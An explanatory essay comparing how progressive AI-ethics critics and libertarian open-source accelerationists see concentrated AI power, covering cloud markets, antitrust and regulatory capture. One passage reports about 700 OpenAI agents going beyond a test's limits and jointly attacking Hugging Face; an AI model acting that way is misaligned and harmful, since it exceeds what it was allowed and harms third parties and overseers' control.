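# Who would hold concentrated AI power? The progressive AI-ethics and libertarian open-source views compared

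## Two camps that put concentrated power first

Most warnings about artificial intelligence concern misuse, loss of control or the concentration of power. Misuse means criminals or hostile governments use AI to hurt people. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and resist correction. Concentration of power means AI gives a small group so much control over everyone else that nobody can take it back. People who hold a concentration-first view rank this danger above the other two.

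Two camps with opposed politics put concentrated power first among their concerns about AI. The progressive AI-ethics camp, made up of left-leaning researchers and campaigners, expects large technology companies to hold power over workers and the public. The libertarian open-source camp includes libertarians, open-source developers, allied investors and "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. This camp expects the state and the few AI companies protected by regulation to hold the power.

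The two camps have similar slogans. *Artificial Power*, a June 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, the progressive camp's best-known research group, says that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and chip entrepreneur who co-founded the accelerationist movement, counted "concentration of the power of AI in the hands of the very few" among the biggest existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. He added that a mix of companies and government would be the worst case, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* of December 2023. The camps are not friendly, though. When Verdon's movement appeared online, the AI researcher and industry critic Timnit Gebru called its members "absolutely bonkers", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

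The line between concentrated power and misuse is blurry. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans", a description that fits a criminal gang as well as a government. People who put concentrated power first worry mainly about cases like the second, where someone gains lasting power that others can no longer challenge.

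### Some terms

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. If the developer publishes the file, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it, though usually without seeing the training data. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner, so the developer can raise the price, change the model or cut someone off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that power permanently, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

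Antitrust is the American name for competition law. It bars competitors from fixing prices or dividing up markets, and it lets the government challenge mergers and sue monopolists.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry turns the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. Lobbying is the obvious route, but a well-meant rule can have the same effect through the cost of complying with it. Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, who used to work at Meta, told Lawfare that compliance costs affect large and small companies differently. A reporting duty that takes five lawyers is a negligible expense for Meta but could put a ten-person start-up out of business.

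### Where the progressive camp came from

The progressive camp began with research on algorithmic harm, the damage that automated decisions do to people applying for loans, looking for work or facing a criminal court. Meredith Whittaker of Google and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research founded the AI Now Institute in 2017. The institute grew out of a 2016 White House symposium on AI's effects on inequality, labour, ethics and health care, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Now Institute*. Algorithmic bias was one of its core subjects, as the institute's *Silicon Valley is stumped* notes.

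Bias research leads fairly naturally to a theory of power. Engineers can fix a biased hiring tool, but that does little for an applicant who never learns that the tool exists and has nobody to appeal to. The AI Now Institute interprets more than a decade of evidence as showing that such systems strengthen the organisations that use them and make it harder for the people affected to contest decisions.

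The camp also grew out of organising by technology workers. Whittaker helped to organise the Google walkout of November 2018, in which 20,000 employees protested over the company's sexual harassment policies, according to the unsigned profile *Meredith Whittaker*. Workers have since begun organising over what their companies build. Huxiu's *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's British staff voted in May 2026 to form a union, and that one of their main demands was that the company refuse to supply the military. At about the same time, more than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive to turn down all classified work.

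The third root is antimonopoly thought, an American tradition that treats private economic dominance as a threat to self-government as well as to prices. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, invited the leaders of the AI Now Institute to advise it on AI. The commission's chair, Lina Khan, was the tradition's most prominent lawyer. By April 2023 the institute had made concentrated power the focus of its annual report (Smith, 2023, *2023 landscape*). The institute quotes Sarah Myers West, now its co-executive director, as saying that month that any meaningful reform had to "start by confronting the concentration of power". The institute takes no corporate money. InfluenceWatch lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among its funders.

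### Where the libertarian camp came from

The libertarian camp began in free-software culture, whose programmers publish their code so that anyone can use, study and change it. Around the turn of the century, they insisted that nobody should restrict the use of such code or hold its writers liable for what users did with it. They had already fought the American government over encryption. The New Atlantis recounts how technologists campaigned for the right to share cryptographic code across borders when export law classed it as a munition. Open weights raise the same dispute, but they are a much more powerful kind of file.

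Libertarianism added a general distrust of the state, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gave the camp a creed. Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long counted AI among its chief worries. In an online conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders bonded over ridiculing effective altruists, AI safety and the "hall monitor" types who wanted to control other people's lives. The movement distrusted central control from the start. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon warned that a top-down system fails once someone corrupts the people at the top.

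The e/acc movement barely exists as an organisation. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who sought allies in it, told The Independent that it seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations. Venture capital supplied the money and the lobbyists. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of their firm, a16z, also complains in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech* of the largest companies' outsize influence on regulation. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a16z argues that open source "combats market concentration", a claim many progressives could agree with. The firm also invests in start-ups, which save money when they can build on free models.

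### Why misuse and loss of control rank lower

Warnings about loss of control grew unusually loud in September 2026, and Franzen lists the main ones. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on AI companies and governments to "pace" the most advanced development.

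Critics in both camps were unpersuaded. Some doubt that AI is as capable as its makers say, and others believe that people use the fear of AI to gain power. Critics tend to treat these as one reason, but either could be true without the other.

Most of the doubt about AI's capabilities comes from the progressive camp. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its 2025 report, disputes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work) is close. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It dismisses hard mathematics benchmarks as tests of a narrow skill at closed questions, and it repeats the view of several scholars that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. In September 2026, Jacobin's *AI Destruction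 Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* still maintained that the technology was plainly not ready for use in war or health care.

The strong form of this doubt has not held up. In the same month, an internal OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in fluid dynamics, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and no human had written a proof for it to remix. Huxiu reports that in July about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had gone beyond the limits of a test and together attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In that attack, AI did something its developer did not want on a large scale, which is evidence against ranking loss of control low because the systems are too weak to cause trouble.

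A narrower doubt is still reasonable, because a system can prove theorems and still make errors that matter in a hospital or a benefits office. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment, according to the institute. Her objection concerns standards of evidence, and it can stand even if AI is very capable.

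The progressive argument about power never depended entirely on AI being weak. The AI Now Institute says its warning holds "whether or not the technology even works well". If models improve with more data and compute, then whoever already owns the data and compute gets the best models, along with the income to buy more. The AI Now Institute concludes that AGI would concentrate power further in the same hands. Capable AI therefore strengthens this part of the case, but it weakens the hope, also in the 2025 report, that the companies' power is inflated and ready to collapse. Investors can overpay for a technology that works, so a crash remains possible, but a crash would not make the models less capable. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (2026) sets aside the question of capability and asks why anyone lets private companies have such power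 over the human future, whether or not extinction is a real prospect.

Accelerationists, by contrast, expect AI to become enormously capable and look forward to it, so they have different reasons for ranking loss of control low. Verdon gave several on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One is that progress will be a steady exponential with no sudden leap, so rivals and open models can stay close behind any leader. Another is that the market will select for AI systems that serve people, much as people bred wolves into dogs. Verdon adds that whoever deploys a harmful system should be liable for it. Verdon also refuses to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, arguing that the future is too chaotic to calculate and that human brains dwell on frightening outcomes, whereas tyranny has a long historical record.

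If the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, as Verdon argues, it is hard to see how he can also call oppression by a few people much more likely. History provides a base rate for tyranny but none for machines more capable than people, and the lack of a base rate does not show that the risk is low. Fridman also asked whether AGI could itself become the dictator. Verdon replied that a single central intelligence has never been the best way to run a complex system. That may be true of companies, but it does not show that no AGI would try to rule. Some accelerationists also have less to fear by their own standards. Beff, for example, professes no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

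Verdon's central argument about power is more pressing if AI is highly capable, because a government and a few companies that alone had such AI would have a larger advantage over everyone else. But the proposed remedy, open models in every hacker's hands, would also put more dangerous abilities within reach of people who want to misuse them.

People in both camps, and some outside them, believe that fear is a route to power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of this belief: companies may talk up danger to make their products look impressive, to distract the public from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues for the second and notes that the executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing. Ball, in *We’re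 all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. From the techno-optimist side, Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that the people telling that story are all "selling you something". Verdon's version is regulatory capture, in which the leading companies write heavy regulations for themselves.

As a claim about motives, this does not fit the evidence well. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, years before he founded an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, is a weaker example, because Alexander counts him among the unaffiliated although he worked at Google until 2023. Even so, a plot would have to include many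 people with nothing to gain.

Capture can happen without a conspiracy, though. Sincere fear can produce a licensing rule that only the largest companies can afford to meet, and Lennard explicitly sets aside what the executives really believe. So the suspicion is a good reason to check which companies each proposed safety rule would favour, but not a good reason to rank loss of control lower, because a danger can be real even if talking about it is profitable.

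### Where the grouping breaks down

Some organisations share concerns with both camps. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face both promote open AI and object to the dominance of a few large companies, but they don't share the accelerationists' hostility to regulation.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have all backed open weights at times, but they are commercial allies, not libertarians. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, Microsoft rents out the computers that run them, and Meta has used free models to weaken rivals that charge for theirs. Both camps regard some of these companies as part of the problem. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon called Nvidia's hold on AI hardware a point of failure, and the AI Now Institute counts Microsoft and Meta among the handful of companies that dominate AI.

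Antimonopoly groups are allies of the progressive camp but have their own tradition. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) credits contributors from the Open Markets Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen. The Open Markets Institute campaigns against monopoly in many industries, not only AI.

"Libertarian" is a loose label too. The New Atlantis mentions an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen Horowitz has ties to the White House, whose officials regularly call the firm's chief lobbyist before anyone else outside government when they weigh AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The camp's thinkers also disagree with one another. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency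 network Ethereum, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI at all.

### Four questions about any concentration of power

"Concentrated power" can mean almost anything, so it helps to put the same questions to every case.

1. Who holds the power? It may be a company, a government agency, or several of them acting together.
2. By what means did they get it? Owning scarce compute is one route, and a law that keeps competitors out is another.
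3. What could they do with it? Raising prices, replacing workers and watching a whole population are very different abilities.
4. Who or what could check them? Courts, elections, unions, rival companies and freely available models all might, and each works only against some kinds of power. A rival's cheaper model can discipline a company that overcharges, but it does little for a worker whose employer buys that model instead.

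## The progressive account, in which technology companies hold the power

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* is the fullest statement of the progressive account. Its central claim is that a handful of companies dominate AI because they already owned most of what AI needs, namely data centres, data and routes to customers.

The institute had made much the same claim two years earlier in *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), which said that "there is no AI without Big Tech" and listed three advantages the companies had. They had more data about people's behaviour than anyone else, they owned the computing power, and politicians had begun to treat them as national assets in a race with China. The report called start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that rented its servers and hoped it would buy them.

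Some AI startups have grown a lot since. By mid-2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The AI Now Institute still argued that the main players had hardly changed, and named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim is odd because half of these companies did not exist at the start of 2015. The institute's defence is that OpenAI relies on Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's, so much of its case depends on how heavily the two startups rely on those backers.

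### Compute, data and distribution

Around 2012 it became clear that existing AI methods worked much better with more data and computing power. Each increase in scale raises the cost of a leading model, so fewer organisations can afford the machines and the rest have to rent them. They keep paying rent after training, because every chatbot answer also uses computing time. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the chapter on market structure in the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, concludes that cloud companies collect money at both stages, even while everyone else is still finding out whether AI products are profitable.

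In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to upset this arrangement by releasing a model that was about as good as OpenAI's latest but took far less computing power to train. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lost nearly 17% of its market value in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute says they rose because cloud companies can charge more for computing if it stays scarce, and people will use far more of it if it gets cheap. Economists call this rise in use the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

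The institute's argument deserves some suspicion because it concludes that the same companies win either way. Cheaper computing helps the companies that own it only if use grows by more than the price falls, and nobody can know that in advance. So far events have supported the institute's argument, since the largest companies raised their spending on data centres steeply after DeepSeek.

The data advantage looks weaker than it did in 2023. Kak and Myers West put it first on their list, and Microsoft was a good example. It had threatened to restrict some customers' access to Bing search data because those customers were building rivals to GPT-4. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a search engine or a social network. Private data may matter more for selling things with AI than for training it. Meta, for instance, can use AI to produce many versions of an advertisement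 and test them on people whose tastes it already knows.

Distribution means the ability to put a product in front of customers. Microsoft has office software, Apple has phones, and Google has a search engine. A federal court ruled in 2024 that the search engine was an illegal monopoly, and Google then built its AI model, Gemini, into it. The institute expects distribution to matter more as models become interchangeable. A company selling one of ten similar models needs a way to reach people. This is presumably why OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser when the government asked a court to make Google sell it.

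### How investment turns into dependence

OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is the best-known case. Microsoft supplied computing power at a steep discount, and in return OpenAI committed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to give Microsoft part of its future revenue. By mid-2025 the companies had made the arrangement less exclusive, but according to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and took 20% of its revenue. Azure was also still the only cloud that offered OpenAI's API, the interface other companies use to build its models into their products.

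In these deals, a hyperscaler typically invests in a developer, which then spends much of the investment on the hyperscaler's cloud. The hyperscaler gets both cloud revenue and a stake in the developer's success. Amazon and Google both have such arrangements with Anthropic.

A developer can depend on a cloud company without being controlled by it, and the institute itself describes the newer deals as mutual dependence. In mid-2025 Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, while OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would shut Microsoft out of OpenAI's most advanced technology. In their settlement that October, Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27% and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which promised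 to spend $30 billion on Azure. The leading developers can play one cloud company off against another, but they have made each new deal with the same few suppliers.

Even some rival cloud companies depend on the hyperscalers. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company with Nvidia among its investors, went public in 2025. Its financial documents showed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on large technology companies such as Microsoft, the companies it was trying to compete with.

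### Dependent governments

Much of the AI in public services comes from consultancies and little-known software firms. California awarded nearly $236 million in contracts to five vendors, including Deloitte and Salesforce, to overhaul its unemployment system. The AI Now Institute argues that the largest cloud companies still benefit, because so many of these vendors use their cloud services.

The institute distinguishes cloud computing from electricity, which a bakery can use without propping up a power monopoly. It argues that cloud companies have their own AI models to sell and make their services hard to leave. If Deloitte already relies on Google's cloud, Gemini is the easiest model for it to build into a government contract. An agency could then come to depend on Google without having chosen it. This is more a prediction than a finding, since the institute writes only that cloud companies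 are "likely" to push their models this way.

The worry about relying on a single provider is better supported. Kak and Myers West recalled that many governments needed the large companies' infrastructure for basic functions during the pandemic. If banks, hospitals and schools all use one provider, one failure can stop them all at once, whatever the provider's intentions.

### Too big, or too strategic, to fail

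In banking, a company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government has to rescue it, which lets the company take risks at public expense. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that AI companies are working their way into this position. They have bet enormous sums on scale, and their shares now make up a large part of ordinary investment funds. Seven technology companies accounted for more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A crash in AI would therefore hurt millions of savers who never chose to bet on it, and a government that wants to avoid a crash has a reason to keep the investment going.

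Governments can do this by buying AI products or by making data centres easier and cheaper to build. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for rapid construction, and many states offer tax breaks. The institute compares such help to the bailouts of carmakers and banks, but says those industries had already proved their worth to the public. The comparison is loose, because land and permits are not a rescue and private investors have funded most of the boom. The institute is more convincing when it warns that public support for one expensive way of building AI makes it harder to change course later.

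Other critics point to different sources of pressure. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes an industry that now seems "too strategic to fail" because the federal government has built the AI race into its bureaucracy. On this account, even a small AI company might expect government help if officials thought it important to national security. The Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* counts the world's largest financial firms among the power holders and attributes the rush to build to their alliance with technology companies rather than to consumer demand.

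These critics disagree about what a crash would do. The AI Now Institute hopes that the companies' power is ready to collapse, which suggests that a crash would be an opportunity, but in its chapter on market structure the institute writes that "the house always wins". Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, likewise warns that the dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals in a bust unless regulators act first, and compares AI with the American railways. This outcome seems more likely than a collapse of the companies' power, at least for companies like Google and Microsoft, which have other large businesses to support them. A developer that depends on new investment every year is much more vulnerable.

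### What the critics expect the companies to do

The progressive camp mostly fears that companies will do what they already do on a larger scale. One example is personal pricing, in which a seller uses data about each customer to work out the most they will pay. Employers can set wages in a similar way, which is part of a wider dispute over AI and bargaining power at work. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* describes the Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which collected confidential data from landlords and used an algorithm to recommend inflated rents. Landlords used its pricing technology for more than three million homes.

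The camp also holds to its original fear, that people cannot contest automated decisions. Michigan spent $47 million on a system to detect benefit fraud and used it to accuse more than 60,000 residents. About 70% of the system's determinations were wrong. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor led officials to falsely accuse tens of thousands of people of cheating on childcare benefits. The institute points out that the public knows of such cases only because some victims found out what had happened and went to court.

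These examples are good evidence that automated systems can strengthen whoever uses them, but weaker evidence that large technology companies hold the power. The State of Michigan held power over its benefit claimants, and landlords held power over their tenants. The same things would have happened if Google and Microsoft had been much smaller. To connect the two claims, the institute has to rely on its argument about vendors and cloud providers. Even if that argument is right, breaking up the cloud providers would not give claimants a right of appeal. That is probably why the institute also proposes bans, for example on using AI to deny health insurance claims.

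On political power, the institute accuses technology billionaires of buying newspapers and elections, and it treats the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Musk led in 2025, as a preview. *Consulting the Record* argues that it hardly mattered whether DOGE's AI worked, or whether DOGE was using any, because talk of AI and efficiency gave its staff a justification for gaining access to data across federal agencies. In that case, a person from the industry took state power directly, without needing a monopoly.

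### Ideas or incentives?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres explain the companies' motives differently. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that so many people in the field treat building AGI as an obvious goal, even though nobody has clearly defined it, because of a group of overlapping movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, members of these movements hope to use technology to transcend human limits, and some give great weight to the enormous numbers of people who might live in the far future.

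Gebru and Torres trace this outlook to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They also trace early funding for leading AI companies to people in these movements. Someone who believes that AGI will decide the fate of trillions of future people can excuse almost any harm to people alive now, and can feel entitled to decide for everyone. Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI centralises power while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the companies escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems with defined tasks, because engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for.

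Kak and Myers West see much less need for an ideological explanation. They write that AI companies want "growth, profit, and rosy market valuations", as all corporations do. Replacing a few executives and funders could change a great deal if ideology is the main cause, but if the main causes are ownership and profit, the replacements would soon behave like their predecessors.

The ownership explanation is more convincing than the TESCREAL account. Amazon and Microsoft would want to sell computing power whatever their executives thought about the far future. The TESCREAL account also groups together people who want opposite things, since many effective altruists campaign to slow AI down. And an idea's origins do not show that it is false. Still, Gebru and Torres have a point, because profit alone does not easily explain why founders set out to build AGI years before anyone could sell it.

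### The state as customer, partner and check

The progressive camp sees the state as a supporter of the companies as well as their victim. The state gives them steady income by buying their products, often for the armed forces, the police and prisons, and it supplies land, permits and diplomatic support. The Climate and Community Institute adds that AI investors have taken government posts from which they shape federal policy, while officials neglect to enforce antitrust law.

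The same critics also expect the state to act as a check, and the AI Now Institute has a long list of proposals. The most drastic is structural separation, which bars a company that controls one level of an industry from competing at another. Cloud companies could not sell their own general-purpose AI models, and chip designers could not invest in AI developers. The institute would also stop the largest cloud companies from investing in or partnering with competing AI companies, an idea that the Justice Department proposed in its case against Google's search monopoly and later revised. Milder rules would stop a cloud company from favouring its own products or punishing customers who build rival ones.

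Regulators have fallen far short of this. The institute blames laws designed for ordinary mergers, which may not cover partnerships that give one company influence over another without a purchase. Nvidia's purchases of the start-ups Deci AI and OctoAI were too small to require a review under American law. Regulators also lack staff who understand the technology. As of January 2025, the institute knew of only two law-enforcement agencies with the skills to investigate AI, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both agencies' technical teams have shrunk considerably since.

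The courts have been a disappointment too. In June 2025 the institute listed the government's cases against Google and Meta as big legal victories. That September a judge declined to make Google sell Chrome, partly because generative AI had brought new competition to search. In November another judge ruled that the government had failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly.

If the companies have captured the government as thoroughly as these critics believe, it is hard to see why that government would break them up. The AI Now Institute answers that the pressure has to come from outside, through unions, local campaigns, state legislatures and private lawsuits. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) looks past the current administration and asks how the United States could use its "extraordinary state power" for more equal innovation led by workers. The antimonopolists are warier of state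 ownership. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (November 2026) called government shareholdings in AI companies fundamentally unworkable.

### How concentrated is the industry?

Cloud computing is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. In 2025 the market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received about 30% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%. These shares cover all kinds of cloud computing, not only AI. According to one forecast that the AI Now Institute cites, the largest cloud companies will host 60–65% of all AI work by 2030.

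Many of the same companies also own the chips. At the start of 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia but does not spread ownership more widely.

Capital spending has risen fastest. The institute reported that large technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres and related infrastructure in 2024, and that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion in 2025. By early 2026 the same four companies were planning to spend around $650 billion that year. Very few other organisations could match that, though companies afraid of losing to each other would also be likely to spend heavily.

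In July 2026, France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the AI agent sector (Clubic, *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google*, 2026). The sector is very concentrated, but two of the three companies are newcomers.

### Following one payment

To see how money moves through these layers, suppose a law firm pays a start-up $100 a month for an application that checks contracts. The start-up pays OpenAI for the model the application runs on, and OpenAI pays part of its revenue to Microsoft. The example is made up except for Microsoft's share, which was 20% of OpenAI's revenue under the terms of mid-2025.

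1. The start-up pays OpenAI $40 to use the model and pays Microsoft $5 to host the application on Azure. It keeps $55 for staff, marketing and profit.
2. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its $40, which is $8. It also pays Microsoft $20 for the computing power that runs the model, and keeps $12.
3. Microsoft has now received $33 from three sources. If it spends 40 cents on chips for every dollar of computing it sells, $10 goes to Nvidia. Microsoft keeps $23 to cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit.

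A third of the law firm's payment ends up with Microsoft's cloud business, more than twice as much as OpenAI keeps. The split would change under other assumptions, and a large share of the payment does not in itself amount to power. Power depends on whether OpenAI and the start-up could easily take their business elsewhere.

### The economic case against the critics

Economists and lawyers who oppose early intervention say that all this describes a competitive market. *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* makes the case most clearly. It was published by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group sceptical of much antitrust enforcement. The paper observes that several years into the boom, OpenAI rather than one of the old giants is the most visible company in consumer AI, while Anthropic seems to have an edge in sales to businesses. It argues that Google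 should have won easily if owning data centres, data and distribution decided the outcome. ICLE also cites the rapid pace of new model releases as a sign of intense rivalry.

Under the legal standard, a company has durable market power if it can keep its prices high, or its quality low, for a long time without losing many customers to competitors. Being large or temporarily ahead is not enough. ICLE says that in AI "durable market power and demonstrable competitive harm remain elusive".

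ICLE also worries about the harm that regulators' mistakes could do, and draws on a 2024 paper by the law professor Jonathan Barnett. He criticises regulators who presume that certain practices by large companies are harmful unless the companies prove otherwise. In a young industry, a partnership that seems to trap a start-up may give it the computing power it needs to compete. OpenAI, for example, might never have become a threat to Google without Microsoft's money and computers.

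ICLE's best point is that the large companies are a check on the new leaders. If regulators kept Google out of AI models, OpenAI would have one fewer serious rival. Structural separation could have this effect unless Google spun off its AI business as an independent company that could afford to compete. The AI Now Institute would need to show that the new company could pay for its own computing, which the institute's own account of the industry suggests would be hard.

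### Rivalry among models, concentration underneath

The critics' best reply is that both descriptions can be true at once, because they concern different layers. Suppose, in the payment example, that a price war with a rival developer forces OpenAI to halve what it charges the start-up, from $40 to $20, while its computing costs stay the same. The middle column of the table shows the result, and the last column shows what happens if engineers also find a way to run the model with half the computing power.

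| What each company keeps of the $100 | At the start | Model price halves | Model price and computing both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $55 | $75 | $75 |
| Model developer | $12 | −$4 | $6 |
| Cloud company | $23 | $19 | $13 |
| Chip supplier | $10 | $10 | $6 |

The price war greatly helps the start-up and badly hurts the developer, but it costs the cloud company only $4 and the chip supplier nothing. Fierce competition between models can therefore leave cloud and chip suppliers almost unaffected. Greater efficiency hurts them more. The cloud company would need nearly 1.8 times as many customers to get back to where it started, which is why much of the AI Now Institute's case depends on the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use. Whittaker and co-authors argue that open weights alone would not change the suppliers' position, because somebody still has to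 own the machines that run the models.

The example assumes that the cloud company never has to cut its own prices. It would have to if customers readily moved between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the evidence suggests that they don't. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each held 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. This is much stronger evidence of durable market power than anything the critics have about AI models. However, it covers only one country and mostly ordinary business computing, and a giant customer like OpenAI has more bargaining power than a hospital does.

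Model developers can also become gatekeepers. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* warns that they supply start-ups with an essential input while selling competing products, and can "pull the plug at will". Anthropic, for example, sells both the models on which rival programming tools run and its own tool, Claude Code. The paper proposes neutrality rules that would require developers to treat all their business customers alike. This programme is much friendlier to AI than the AI Now Institute's, since it aims at more and better AI products, while the institute wants innovation "without AI at the center".

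The antimonopolists argue in the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that personal agents could extend the problem to everyone else. Colville (2026), who introduces the report in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, calls the prospect of agents for ordinary people exciting but fears that one or a few companies will control them. People already use agents to book restaurants, compare health insurance and register with doctors. A company that ran most people's agents could influence which restaurants and insurers got their business, and few users would see the options their agent had passed over.

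ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* accepts that concerns about established platforms remain important, but argues that AI may change who the intermediaries are, so rules written for the old ones could soon be out of date. The French authority's opinion describes how competing chatbots could turn into something more like a gateway, but it is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law, as PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports. Much will depend on how easily people can leave. An agent that has spent two years learning someone's habits, and holds the passwords to their accounts, will be much harder to replace than a chatbot. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ties AI's expected economic gains to markets in which newcomers can enter and users can switch easily.

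## The libertarian account, in which the state and the firms it protects hold the power

Libertarians also worry that a few companies will dominate AI, but they think those companies would need the government's help to stay dominant. In an open market, a company that overcharges or stops improving loses customers to a rival, but if the law keeps rivals out, the company can do both for years.

Libertarians fear the state itself as well as the firms it protects, because it could use AI to watch its citizens, censor them or run much of their lives. A remedy for one danger may do nothing about the other. For example, repealing a licensing law would expose a protected company to competition, but it wouldn't stop the police from buying its software.

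### Andreessen's two essays

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Three weeks later, in the camp's best-known text, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) warned of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". On a podcast, he said that big companies wanted a business nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", according to Fortune (2023).

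Andreessen spends most of the essay responding to five fears about AI. He rejects four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs or make inequality much worse. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help people do bad things, but thinks criminal law already covers those things and that defenders can use AI too.

Andreessen comes closest to a theory of corporate power in his reply on inequality. He argues that the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so prices fall until nearly everyone has it. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to build cheaper cars. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) added an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates.

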